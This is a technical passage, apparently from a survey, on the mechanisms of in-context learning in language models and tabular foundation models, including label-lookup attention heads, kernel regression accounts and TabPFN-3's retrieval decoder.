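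Matching identical tokens is not enough to label a new example. If a prompt lists film reviews, each followed by a colon and a label, and ends with a new review and a colon, a head that looked only for tokens preceded by a colon would attend to all the labels equally and return their average. Olsson and colleagues proposed that large models contain "fuzzy" induction heads, which match similar items as well as identical ones, and that these account for most in-context learning. They had causal evidence for small models, where removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational: induction heads formed at the point in training when in-context learning improved sharply. They measured in-context learning broadly, as the difference between a model's loss on the 500th token of a text and on the 50th.

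### Tracing a lookup with paired prompts

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, worked out how fuzzy matching works in a labelling task. Each prompt is a list of short sentences, each followed by an arrow and a label. For instance, "The soup was cold and the waiter rude" has the label "bar", and a sentence about a lovely evening has the label "foo". The prompt ends with a new sentence and an arrow. If the new sentence is a complaint, the correct next word is "bar".

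Most of the experiments used Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters and 36 layers. Gao and Gao repeated the main experiments in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. All three are *base models*, trained to predict text but not tuned to follow instructions.

The experiments measure the *margin*, which is the log probability of the right label minus the log probability of the wrong one, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). At a margin of 2 nats, the right label is about seven times as probable as the wrong one. A negative margin means the wrong label is more probable.

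To find out which internal vectors carry a piece of information, Gao and Gao wrote pairs of prompts that matched token for token except in one place, such as a single sentence. They ran the model on both prompts, then reran the first with selected vectors replaced by those from the second. If this moved the margin as far as switching to the whole second prompt did, those vectors carried the difference. They also removed heads by replacing their output with its average over many prompts, and removed random heads from the same layers as a control. They tested each group of heads on prompts they hadn't used to choose it.

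### What a label position stores

By the time the model reaches the new sentence, the vector at each label's position holds both the label, which serves as the value, and the class of the preceding sentence, which serves as the key. Two experiments varied these separately. One swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt with 12 examples and left the sentences unchanged. The other kept the labels but replaced one of six sentences with a sentence from the other class so that, for example, "foo" followed a complaint.

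The table shows the effect on Qwen3-4B's margin in nats. The last two columns show the effect when only the keys or only the values at the label positions changed, in the eight heads that attend most sharply to matching labels:

| Change to the prompt | Whole prompt changed | Keys only, eight heads | Values only, eight heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the two labels | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| Replace one sentence with one of the other class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |

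Labels therefore act through the values and sentences through the keys, though the eight heads account for only part of each effect. Changing the values at the label positions in all heads of layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86% of the effect of exchanging the labels.

In a third experiment, replacing a sentence with another of the same class and length changed the margin by 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The similarity function is therefore much coarser than the Gaussian kernels in the earlier examples. A complaint about cold soup and a complaint about a late train count as equally similar to a new complaint, because only the class of a stored sentence affects the answer.

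The evidence for the key is weaker outside Qwen3-4B. On larger sets of prompts, replacing a sentence with one from the other class moved the margin by only 0.23 nats in Llama and 0.33 in SmolLM3, about a tenth as much as in Qwen3-4B. The direction was the same, and in Llama the effect ran through the middle layers, as the account predicts.

About twenty heads in layers 10 to 23 write the keys by attending from each label back to the words of its sentence. No single head accounts for more than 5% of the effect. When there are two classes, one direction in the vector space is enough for the key, with one class on each side.

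However many examples the prompt contained, the keys never encoded some rules, such as word parity (whether a count is odd or even), the third letter of a word, and rules about digits. The model does not represent any of these features linearly, meaning that no weighted sum of a vector's components recovers them. Gao and Gao then added the key direction by hand, both at the labels that matched the new item's class and at the end of the prompt. This raised accuracy on parity from 50% to 71%. Adding the direction in only one of the two places did not help, and neither did adding a random direction.

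The experimenters supplied the parity themselves, so this result shows that the later steps can use a key they are given, but not that the model can compute one. In this kind of lookup, examples can teach a model which label goes with which class, but only for classes that its earlier layers already distinguish.

### How the query finds its matches

At the final arrow, two heads in layers 22 and 23 write the class of the new sentence. Swapping the new sentence for one from the other class changed the margin by 1.33 nats, and replacing only the outputs of these two heads produced 40% of that change. Replacing the outputs of random pairs of heads from the same layers changed the margin by less than 0.05 nats.

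These heads write the class in a direction almost unrelated to the one that stores it in the keys (cosine 0.07), so the match depends on separate query and key matrices to relate the two directions. This is level 1 on the interpretability scale of Miftachov and colleagues, because the query and the examples do not share a space.

About ninety upper-layer heads, which Gao and Gao call *readers*, then compare the query with the keys and copy out the matching labels. Each computes its own softmax average, and later layers turn the sum into a prediction. Removing twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers changed it by 0.02. The largest effect of removing a single reader was 0.09 nats.

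The model uses many readers, although a single reader's attention already weakly distinguishes the classes. Part of the reason is that no head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 nats requires at least seven heads. With rare words as labels, removing 17 of the 20 readers lowered the margin by 0.89 nats, and quadrupling the output of the remaining three recovered only about half of the loss, so the removed readers must also carry information that these three lack.

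### When the lookup opens

Softmax weights add up to one, so a head must attend to something even when the prompt contains nothing useful. In these models, the readers put their spare attention on the first token of the prompt, which researchers call an *attention sink*. A reader that attends mostly to the sink copies no label.

Qwen3-4B retrieved labels reliably when some labels in the prompt repeated. In a two-class task, it gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six. Accuracy can fall below 50% because the model can answer with any word, and when every label in the prompt was different, it produced one of those labels only 10% of the time. The model could also retrieve a label that appeared only once, provided that other labels repeated.

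The signal takes shape in three steps:

1. Sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 attend from each label to earlier copies of the same token, and so mark repeats.
2. Heads in layers 20 to 23 average these marks over all the labels and write the result at the final arrow, as a single direction.
3. That direction changes the readers' queries, so the first token's score falls relative to the scores of the matching labels.

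Gao and Gao added this direction by hand to prompts without repeated labels. In three strong readers, the first token's score fell by 1.75, 3.25 and 3.65 relative to the matching labels, so the ratio of weight on the matching labels to weight on the first token rose about 6- to 38-fold. A random direction of the same length changed the scores by at most 0.2.

Parts of this mechanism are still unexplained. Removing the sixteen repeat-detecting heads eliminated only about half of the difference in the signal between prompts with and without repeats, and Gao and Gao do not know where the other half comes from. Only a quarter to a third of the signal's effect on the answer passed through the queries of the twenty readers they tested. The switch is weaker in Llama, which gave a label on 67% of prompts without repeats. The link from the repeat-detecting heads to the model's answers was clear only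 in Qwen3-4B.

Gao and Gao trained a small transformer with 3.4 million parameters on an artificial version of the task to find out why a model would learn such a switch. When a lookup always gave the right answer, no switch developed, and the model did equally well with and without repeated labels. They then made the answer unpredictable whenever no label repeated. A switch developed in all four training runs that learned the task, and margins were about 9 nats with repeats and 2 without. In ordinary text, a single pairing of a sentence and a word is weak evidence of a rule, so pretrained language models may have learned to require a second one.

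### The pull of the latest label

Unlike kernel regression, the readers depend on the order of the reference set. Their scores rise by 0.5 to 0.85 from the first label to the last, so the last label gets roughly twice the weight of the first when both match equally well.

Another 24 heads, in layers 22 to 34, counter this by lowering the probability of the most recent label. Removing them raised the average margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for 24 random heads, but the model then favoured whichever label came last. The correction works on average but not for every prompt, since shuffling the examples moved the margin by more than one nat on half of the prompts.

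### A formula for the weight on matching labels

The readers use an ordinary softmax, so a short calculation gives the total weight that one of them puts on matching labels. Suppose the prompt contains $N$ labels, of which $n$ match the query's class. Assume that all matching labels have the same score, $L$. Only differences between scores affect a softmax, so we can set the score of every non-matching label to zero. After exponentiation, each matching label counts $e^L$ and each non-matching label counts $e^0 = 1$. Let $c$ be the total for everything else in the prompt, including the first token. The weight on the matching labels is their share of the whole:

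$$m = \frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L} + (N-n) + c}.$$

Each head has its own $L$ and $c$. Gao and Gao fitted them on prompts with 12 examples from two, three, four or six classes, so that $n$ was 6, 4, 3 or 2. An invented head with $e^L = 10$ and $c = 20$ shows what the formula predicts:

| Examples in the prompt | Classes | Matching labels | Predicted weight on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 6 | 0.70 |
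| 12 | 6 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 18 | 2 | 9 | 0.76 |

The formula matched the measured weights to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen3-4B and 124 of 125 in Llama. Because the formula has two adjustable numbers per head, a close match is easy to get, so Gao and Gao kept the fitted numbers and used them to predict the weights on prompts with only one example per class. The median error was 0.07 in Qwen3-4B and 0.04 in Llama. These are good predictions overall, but many of these heads put only a few percent of their weight on labels, and for them an error of 0.07 is large.

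The formula failed on prompts with 18 examples. Gao and Gao had set a median error of 0.07 as the limit for success, and the errors were 0.15 and 0.13. The predicted weight was too high for more than 90% of the heads.

The failure comes from treating $c$ as a constant. The sharpest readers in Qwen3-4B put 34–36% of their weight on the first token at both prompt lengths, however many labels matched, whereas a constant $c$ would make that share fall with each extra matching label. The total weight on the matching labels also hardly changed. In one head it was 18% with six matching labels and 19% with nine, so each label's share fell by about a third. We should expect this if the first token's share is fixed, because the split of the remaining weight then depends on the proportion of labels that match. With two classes, that proportion is one half whether the prompt has 12 examples or 18.

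Gao and Gao cannot explain why the attention shares are fixed. A softmax can produce fixed shares only if the scores change as the prompt grows, so the similarity between a query and a stored label depends on what else is in the prompt.

### Labels that already have a meaning

With real words as labels, a model can also draw on what the words mean, and this can conflict with the examples. Gao and Gao labelled sentences about animals and food with the words "animal" and "food", then exchanged the two words, and did the same with three other pairs of classes. With the natural labels, the examples and the meanings both favour the right answer, so the margin is the sum of their effects. With exchanged labels, it is the difference. This makes it possible to solve for each effect, here in nats for four sizes of Qwen3:

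| Parameters | Effect of the examples | Effect of word meaning | Margin with exchanged labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | +0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | +0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | +1.05 |

When the labels in a prompt are exchanged, the smallest model is split between following the examples and following the labels' usual meanings, while the largest follows the examples. Earlier work had found that only large models follow exchanged labels. All four model sizes had the readers, the repeat signal and the heads that push against labels, so the change seems to come from these parts growing stronger.

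### How far the account reaches

Gao and Gao tested whether the heads they identified are enough. At the final position, they kept those heads, 189 of the 1,152 in Qwen3-4B, and replaced the output of every other head with its output on a different prompt. The margin with invented labels rose by 0.89 to 1.26 nats. Keeping 189 random heads from the same layers instead lowered it by 0.64 to 0.98 nats. The test covers only the step that reads the stored labels, because the label positions ran as normal.

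The prompts had two to six classes, usually two. The sentences were short, almost every label was a single token, and apart from the failed 18-example test, no prompt had more than 12 examples. The detailed work covers three base models of three to four billion parameters. The same 189 heads still performed the lookup in the version of Qwen3-4B tuned to follow instructions. There is no evidence for models above eight billion parameters or for longer tasks.

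### Reconstructing predictions by kernel regression

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, had reached a similar view from theory. They assume that a model's training text comes from a mixture of *hidden Markov models*, in which an unobserved state determines each word and changes at random from one word to the next. They prove that the best possible prediction for a prompt of labelled examples then approaches a kernel regression as the number of examples grows. Two inputs count as similar if they have similar effects on the hidden state, and therefore on what is likely to follow. Part of the remaining error shrinks with more examples, but the rest does not, and is larger when the task is less like the training text.

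They then looked for this kernel in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. For each of its 448 heads, they used the attention on each example as a kernel weight, computed the weighted vote of the labels, and compared the result with the model's answer. On film reviews labelled by sentiment, the best head's vote matched the model's answer 89.2% of the time. On five other tasks, the best head for each task matched it 63–84% of the time. When they used the same head for all six tasks, the match rate was 62–82%.

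These figures are less impressive than they look because they come from the best of 448 heads and, with two equally common labels, two random votes agree half the time. Han and colleagues changed nothing inside the model, so a head's attention may reflect a decision that earlier layers had already made. Gao and Gao address that problem by swapping vectors, though in other models and with simpler prompts.

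In both accounts, the value holds the label and the key holds information about the input, but the accounts describe the similarity differently. Han and colleagues found that attention correlated, though not strongly, with how similar the model's next-word predictions were when it read each of two inputs alone. In Gao and Gao's experiments, attention depended only on the class. The two measures may give similar results on sentiment tasks, because complaints tend to have similar continuations.

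Han and colleagues noted that kernel regression could not explain why the order of examples affects a model's answers. One explanation is that the attention heads that read labels give more weight to later ones, and the model corrects for this imperfectly.

### Induction heads or function-vector heads

A model could also use the examples in its prompt to identify the task, then do it from memory. If the prompt pairs "France" with "Paris" and "Japan" with "Tokyo", the right answer for "Kenya" is "Nairobi". A weighted average of the labels in the prompt could not produce this answer, because "Nairobi" does not appear there.

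Researchers have found attention heads that seem to support this second method. A *function vector* is a summary of a task, made by adding up the outputs of a few heads. When researchers add it to a model's internal vectors on a prompt without examples, the model performs the task. To find these heads, called *function-vector heads*, they shuffle the labels in a prompt so that the examples are useless. They then replace one head's output with its average on intact prompts for the same task and measure how much the probability of the right answer recovers.

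Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads of each kind did not overlap in seven of the models and overlapped by 5–15% in the rest. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples more than removing induction heads did, especially in larger models. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing only the induction heads that were not also function-vector heads reduced accuracy no more than removing random heads did.

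Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, had reported the opposite. They asked Llama-3-8B to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if two letters alternated and "Bar" if the letters were random. With ten examples, the model was right 91.3% of the time. Removing the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores, about ten heads, cut this to 59.7%. Removing the same number of random heads cut it only to 85.9%. They also kept the high-scoring heads but blocked their attention to tokens that had followed a similar token, including the labels. Accuracy was then 65.3%, so most of the drop from removing these heads came from losing that attention pattern.

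Yin and Steinhardt offer three reasons for the conflict:

- **Measures.** In most of their models, removing induction heads did more damage to the measure of Olsson and colleagues, the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, while removing function-vector heads did more damage to accuracy with examples.
- **Overlap.** Induction heads score fairly high as function-vector heads too, and earlier studies did not separate the two effects.
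- **Size.** The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, and much of the earlier work used small models.

Only the second reason applies to Crosbie and Shutova, who measured accuracy with examples in large models. The choice of task may be another reason. Crosbie and Shutova's abstract tasks used a few arbitrary labels that all appeared in the prompt, which suits a lookup. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, such as naming capitals or antonyms, require the model to supply answers from its weights.

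The usual induction score may also miss the heads that matter for labelling, because it measures literal repetition of random tokens. In Llama-3.2-3B, Gao and Gao found that the 16 heads with the highest induction scores were separate from the readers, the heads that match by class. The 16 heads kept the readers' attention on the first token, and removing them raised the margin by about a nat. So even if models can do without high-scoring induction heads, they may still need a lookup by similarity. The categories of heads are also loose. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes induction heads that copy concepts several tokens long, and cites other researchers' finding that function-vector heads perform a kind of induction over abstract variables.

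Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, found that a prompt's function vector is also close to a weighted sum of the function vectors its examples produce separately, with an average cosine of at least 0.925. They recorded each example's vector by letting the model's final token attend only to that example. In a label lookup, the weights reflect how well each example matches the query. Here, on ordinary tasks, they depended mostly on position, with later examples counting more. When some examples were ambiguous, the weights reflected how well each example identified the task, so the clear ones got more weight. For instance, if the task is to capitalise words, an example that is already capitalised could equally mean "copy the word".

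Function-vector heads can work against each other too. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) examined candidate heads in three Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, using prompts that label pairs of numbers A or B by a hidden rule. Some heads supported the correct label and others suppressed it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The models were weak at the task, and the largest gain was from 54.6% to 61.4%. In that case, removing both groups together left the average preference for the correct label almost unchanged, so a test that removes all the candidates at once can miss strong effects in opposite directions.

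*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) supports Yin and Steinhardt on accuracy. It compares a standard model with one that gained layers during training and one that passes its input through the same layers repeatedly. In all three, removing function-vector heads did more damage to accuracy with examples, while removing induction heads did more damage to the loss measure. Removing larger shares of induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the standard one on both measures.

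## How tabular models look up labels in a training table

A tabular foundation model reads a labelled table together with some unlabelled rows and predicts the missing labels in one pass through the network. The labelled rows, which users call the training table, are its *reference rows*. They correspond to the examples in a language model's prompt.

One recent tabular model has a lookup built into its last step, so a program can read the weight it gives each reference row. In language models, researchers had to trace the lookup through dozens of attention heads.

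### The decoder of TabPFN-3

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a model released in May 2026 and pretrained only on synthetic tables. To make each table, a program draws a random *structural causal model*, a set of variables linked by cause and effect, and samples rows from it. The network receives labels for some of the rows and predicts the labels of the others, much as Matching Networks did in their episodes.

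The first TabPFN handled about 1,000 rows, while TabPFN-3 handles a million if the table has no more than 200 columns. ModernNCA, which learns its similarity function from a single table, performed about as well as tree-based methods. One forward pass of TabPFN-3 beat tuned tree-based models on TabArena, a standard benchmark.

The network turns each row into a single vector in three stages:

1. Attention within each column gives every cell a vector that reflects the distribution of values in that column.
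2. Attention within each row combines the cells into one vector of fixed length.
3. The reference rows attend to one another, and the query rows attend to the reference rows.

The reference rows' labels enter before the first stage and again before the third, so a reference row's final vector depends on its own label and the labels of other rows.

In the classification version, the *decoder*, the part that turns final vectors into a prediction, is one more attention step. The final vector of a query row supplies the query, and the final vectors of the reference rows supply the keys. The value attached to reference row $n$ is its label, coded as a vector $\mathbf{y}_n$ with one position per class. For a given query row, each head $h$ turns scaled dot products into softmax weights $\alpha^{(h)}_n$ in the usual way, apart from a rescaling of the scores that depends on the size of the table.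 The decoder averages these weights over its $H$ heads, then uses the result to average the labels of the $N$ reference rows:

$$p = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\bar{\alpha}_n\,\mathbf{y}_n, \qquad \bar{\alpha}_n = \frac{\alpha^{(1)}_n + \dots + \alpha^{(H)}_n}{H}.$$

Suppose three flats in the reference set are labelled "cheap", "expensive" and "expensive". If one head gives them weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the first head assigns 60% to "cheap" and the second 20%. The decoder averages the two heads and predicts 40% "cheap" and 60% "expensive". It then takes the logarithms of these probabilities, with a floor that keeps them finite. This only changes their format, because a softmax over the logarithms gives the same probabilities back.

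Each head of the decoder is a kernel regression on the labels because the decoder, unlike an ordinary attention layer, has no matrix that mixes and rescales the outputs of its heads. The final probability of a class is therefore exactly the share of the total attention weight that falls on reference rows of that class.

### Class names and class counts

Earlier versions of TabPFN ended in a feed-forward network with a fixed number of outputs, ten in TabPFN v2. Each output had its own weights, so the network could treat "class 3" differently from "class 7", and it had no output for an eleventh class. In the new decoder, no parameter is specific to a class, so renumbering the classes reorders the values and the probabilities in the same way. The number of parameters depends on the vector length and the number of heads, so the decoder itself would work with any number of classes.

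The model as a whole can handle at most 160 classes. Before the first and third stages, it adds a learned vector for each reference row's class, and pretraining fixed the number of those vectors at 160. Prior Labs point out that a higher limit would add little overhead, since each extra class needs only a few more vectors.

With these class vectors, class names are interchangeable in the decoder but not necessarily in the full model. Renumbering the classes gives the reference rows different vectors at the start, which can change the keys at the end. Older models also depend on class order, and their fixed outputs add to the problem. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, removed this dependence from three older models by splitting each problem into yes-or-no questions, one per class. Accuracy stayed the same, but a ten-class problem takes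 ten runs.

The regression version of TabPFN-3 does not use this decoder. It divides the range of possible labels into bins, predicts a probability for each with a softmax, and computes its answer from those probabilities. Its prediction is therefore not an explicit average of the labels in the table.

Prior Labs credits the idea of a retrieval decoder to Arbel and colleagues and to Koshil and colleagues. Koshil and colleagues' model, SoftKNN-ICL, also predicts with an attention-weighted average of the reference labels, using a dot-product kernel and separate query and key vectors. That puts it at level 1 of Miftachov and colleagues' interpretability scale. TabPFN-3's decoder has the same form.

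TabPFN-3 normally averages the predictions of several *estimators*, which are runs of the network on differently transformed copies of the table. Each run has its own attention weights, so a user who wants to use them to fully explain a prediction has to combine the weights from all the runs.

### Lookup in models without such a decoder

TabPFNv2 ends in a feed-forward network, which could in principle compute anything from the final vectors. Biloš and colleagues asked whether TabPFNv2, Mitra and TabICLv2 still behave as if they looked up labels. TabPFNv2 and Mitra keep a vector for every cell and alternate between attention across rows and attention across columns. TabICLv2, whose architecture Prior Labs adapted for TabPFN-3, compresses each row into one vector before comparing rows.

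For each model, Biloš and colleagues looked for a simple rule that uses the model's internal vectors or attention weights to reproduce its predictions. They used 49 classification datasets of 150 to 2,000 rows, with 80% of the rows as the reference set. To count as faithful, a rule had to match the model's probabilities with a correlation of at least 0.85, come within three percentage points of its accuracy, usually choose the same class as the model, and pass a test that intervenes in the network.

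#### TabPFNv2: a vote among rows

TabPFNv2 has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors had an average accuracy below 50% at most layers up to layer 8. Its accuracy then rose from 47% at layer 8 to 78% at layer 9. Attention between rows is also sharpest at layer 9 on all 49 datasets.

The proposed rule takes the attention weights from the query row to each reference row at layer 9, averages them over the six heads, and adds them up by class. TabPFN-3's decoder does the same calculation, although no one designed layer 9 to do it. The resulting class probabilities had an average correlation of 0.89 with the model's own.

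When Biloš and colleagues replaced the attention weights at layer 9 with equal weights for all the reference rows, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, about the accuracy of always choosing the most common class. The model therefore needs selective attention at that layer. It also depends on other layers, because disabling the feed-forward part of any single layer reduced accuracy to about 0.42.

The vote alone is also less accurate than the model, by five percentage points on average. This exceeds the three-point limit, although the vote met all the criteria on 40 of the 49 datasets. It matches the model best when there are few classes, with an average correlation of 0.93 for two classes and 0.80 for ten. Biloš and colleagues attribute the rest of the signal in those cases to the feed-forward parts of layers 9 to 11.

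The similarity behind this vote is learned. Distance between rows in the original columns explained about 22% of the variation in the attention weights at layer 9, and distance between their vectors at layer 8 explained 48%. A fitted similarity that gave the two rows separate roles explained 60%. Plain nearest neighbours on the layer 9 vectors matched only 54–56% of the model's predictions, while nearest neighbours on the raw columns matched 78–81%. A lookup that relates queries to keys through separate matrices need not place similar rows near each other, and the label lookup in Qwen3-4B does not do so either.

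#### TabICLv2: distance to a class

In TabICLv2's final layer, rows of the same class are close together. Averaging the final vectors of each class into a prototype and assigning the query to the nearest prototype gave 85.4% accuracy, compared with 86.4% for the full model. Voting by attention weight fails for this model. Its attention is never sharp, and once Biloš and colleagues accounted for how close the rows were, it did not favour rows of the query's class on any dataset.

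Much of this arrangement is in place before the last stage, where attention compares the rows with one another. A linear classifier on the vectors entering that stage was already 81% accurate. Making attention uniform in any one of the stage's 12 layers reduced accuracy by at most a few points on average, but doing so in all 12 reduced it to 57%.

Biloš and colleagues then applied each rule to all three models. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

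| Model | Own prediction | Vote by attention | Five nearest neighbours | Class prototypes | New linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 85.4 | 80.4 | 54.7 | 52.3 | 61.7 |
| TabICLv2 | 86.4 | 47.0 | 85.6 | 85.4 | 85.9 |
| Mitra | 86.0 | 81.5 | 78.9 | 76.9 | 77.6 |

TabPFNv2 lost 33 points with prototypes and TabICLv2 lost 39 with the vote, so the two models clearly arrange their information differently. It is less clear that TabICLv2 compares prototypes in particular, because five nearest neighbours did slightly better than prototypes on the same vectors and chose the same class as the model on about 94% of queries. When the rows of each class form a tight cluster, comparing a query with the class average or with individual rows gives nearly the same answer. Matching a model's accuracy is also weak evidence of matching its probabilities. In the first version of TabICL, the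 prototype rule had a calibration error of 0.42, against 0.05 for the model.

Mitra resembles TabPFNv2. The vote was its best simple substitute, but it also missed the three-point limit.

#### Softer lookups for regression

The regression version of TabPFNv2 also seems to average labels at layer 9, but over more rows than the classifier does. The largest weight was about 0.26. Giving all rows equal weight reduced the average $R^2$ (the share of label variation the model explains) from 0.79 to 0.59, a smaller loss than in classification because the attention was already closer to uniform. On nine of ten datasets, the weighted average of the labels had a correlation of at least 0.79 with the model's prediction. On the tenth, a forest-fire dataset, the model did no better than always predicting the mean.

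Broader averages make sense when labels are noisy numbers, as the theory of Collins and colleagues predicts. Biloš and colleagues found no simple rule that reproduced the predictions of the regression version of TabICLv2.

### Attacks based on the inferred mechanism

If a model predicts by a vote among similar rows, wrong labels on the most influential rows should do particular damage. Biloš and colleagues tested this by flipping the labels of the 15% of reference rows that were most often near other rows in the model's internal space. They used these "hub" rows as a proxy for the most attended rows and did not select them by attention weights directly. In a second attack, they replaced every value with its rank in its column, which keeps the order of the values but removes the distances between them. This should hurt a model that compares distances to prototypes.

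The table shows the change in accuracy on 24 datasets, in percentage points:

| Change to the data | TabPFNv2 | TabICLv2 | Mitra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the labels of hub rows | −3.7 | −3.3 | −2.8 |
| Replace values with ranks | −8.0 | −10.1 | −0.4 |

As Biloš and colleagues had predicted, both attacks hurt TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 more than a feed-forward network retrained on the altered table. But the attacks hardly distinguish the two proposed mechanisms. Flipping hub labels, which was meant to disrupt the vote, lowered TabICLv2's score almost as much as TabPFNv2's. The rank attack, which was designed with prototypes in mind, lowered TabPFNv2's score by eight points. These results fit any model that relies on similarity between rows.

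The effect of ranks also varied widely between datasets, with a 95% interval of −18.7 to −3.4 points for TabICLv2. Mitra converts each column to quantiles before anything else, so a change that preserves order makes almost no difference to it. This robustness is unrelated to how Mitra looks up labels.

A third attack, which shrinks the directions in which the data vary most and enlarges the others, lowered TabPFNv2's score by 8.3 points and Mitra's by 8.9. It lowered the newly fitted network's score by at least as much, so the result shows only that altering the table makes any flexible classifier less accurate.

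### Putting an explicit kernel at the end

The vote only approximates TabPFNv2, so its weights explain a prediction imperfectly. Miftachov and colleagues changed the model to make the explanation exact. Their method, KernelICL, starts from TabICL, which normally passes a query row's final 512-number vector to a feed-forward network. They replaced that network with a learned matrix and an explicit kernel, then fine-tuned the whole model on 5,000 batches of 64 synthetic tables.

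A distance-based kernel makes sense only if the vectors for query rows and reference rows are in the same space. In TabICL they are not, because the last stage adds labels to the reference rows and processes them differently, so the same row gets one vector as a reference and another as a query. KernelICL passes the reference rows through that stage a second time as queries and uses the resulting vectors as keys. A row then gets the same vector in either role. The extra pass adds little time on small tables, but on large ones it can as much as double the time needed to compute the vectors.

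Miftachov and colleagues tested three kernels: the exponential dot product, the Gaussian, and a plain vote among the $k$ nearest neighbours. The nearest-neighbour vote has no useful gradient, so it uses vectors trained with the Gaussian kernel. For each table, they chose the sharpness of the first two kernels and the number of neighbours for the third by cross-validation on the reference rows.

They also measured how many rows a prediction rests on, using the *perplexity* of its weights,

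$$\mathrm{PPL}(w) = \exp\!\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \log w_i\right).$$

If a prediction spreads its weight evenly over five rows and ignores the rest, its perplexity is 5. Dividing by the number of reference rows, $n$, gives the *relative perplexity*, which allows comparison between tables of different sizes. The results below are averages over 55 datasets with two classes and between 645 and 109,099 rows:

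| Version | Accuracy | Relative perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL, single run | 83.05% | – |
| Same fine-tuning, feed-forward final layer | 82.91% | – |
| Dot-product kernel | 82.88% | 28.8% |
| Gaussian kernel | 82.87% | 28.6% |
| Nearest neighbours, number tuned | 82.79% | 11.9% |
| Five nearest neighbours | 81.28% | 0.28% |

On this benchmark, a model with a distance-based final layer and tuned kernels was at most 0.12 points less accurate than the fine-tuned model with an opaque feed-forward final layer.

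The explanations are harder to use than the accuracy suggests. With 1,000 reference rows, a relative perplexity of 28.6% means that a prediction uses the equivalent of 286 equally weighted rows, more than a doctor or a loan officer could check by hand. By the same measure, TabPFNv2's attention at layer 9 is spread over about six rows on average. The difference may arise because TabICL tends to cluster rows of the same class, so a query in the middle of a cluster gets much the same answer from ten neighbours as from 300.

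A user can sharpen the kernel after training so that predictions use fewer rows, with some loss of accuracy. Using only five neighbours lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points compared with a tuned number. When predictions used less than 20% of the rows, the Gaussian kernel did better than the dot product, and below 10% the nearest-neighbour version did best. With equally sparse weights, that version was about five points more accurate than nearest neighbours on the raw columns, so the learned vectors matter even with such a simple rule.

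Mapping queries and keys into a shared space also helped. When Miftachov and colleagues used separate maps instead, as SoftKNN-ICL does, the relative perplexity of the dot-product version rose from 28.8% to 47.4%, and accuracy fell slightly. They could not compare with SoftKNN-ICL directly because it has no public implementation.

One detailed analysis of KernelICL used a medical dataset for predicting diabetes from eight measurements. With five neighbours each, KernelICL classified 75.3% of the 154 test patients correctly and ordinary nearest neighbours 68.8%, a difference of ten patients. KernelICL's neighbours were especially similar to the query in blood glucose and body mass index, the main risk factors in the medical literature. They were less similar in insulin and skin thickness than the neighbours that ordinary distance selects. One dataset cannot show that the learned similarity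 generally follows medical knowledge, but a doctor could inspect these neighbours and disagree with the choice.

### Whether one label changes the weight of another

In classical kernel regression, the weights depend only on the inputs, so the prediction is linear in the labels. In the earlier example with a bandwidth of 10 square metres, the 60-square-metre flat had a weight of 65.9%. If its price had been €10,000 higher, the prediction would have been €6,590 higher, whatever the other flats had sold for.

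A model could also use the prices to set the weights. It might give an unusually high price less weight if nearby flats sold for much less than if they sold for a similar amount. Nguyen, Chesneau and Bhan (2026), in *The Standardization Trap*, tested whether tabular models do anything like this. They measured the *sensitivity* of a prediction to each label, meaning its derivative with respect to that label, and how that sensitivity changes when another label changes. With fixed weights, it should not change.

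The obvious test gives false alarms. The software around these models rescales the labels to have a mean of zero and a fixed spread before passing them to the network, so every label vector $\tilde{y}$ that the network receives has the same squared length $r^2$. Consider the rule

$$g(\tilde{y}) = b + a\cdot\tilde{y} + q\left(\lVert\tilde{y}\rVert^2 - r^2\right).$$

For every label vector that can occur, the last term is zero, so the rule has the fixed weights $a$. But the second derivatives of $g$ are $2q$, because they also depend on the values of $g$ for labels with a different spread, which cannot occur. A test based only on non-zero second derivatives would therefore wrongly reject fixed weights.

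Nguyen and colleagues therefore measure only changes that keep the mean and spread of the labels. They then subtract the part of the curvature that is equal in all remaining directions, because a fixed-weight rule can produce only that kind there. Any curvature left over rules out fixed weights. A second measure also subtracts any curvature that could come from transforming each label separately, for instance by capping very high prices, and adding up the results. If any curvature still remains, one label must be changing the influence of another.

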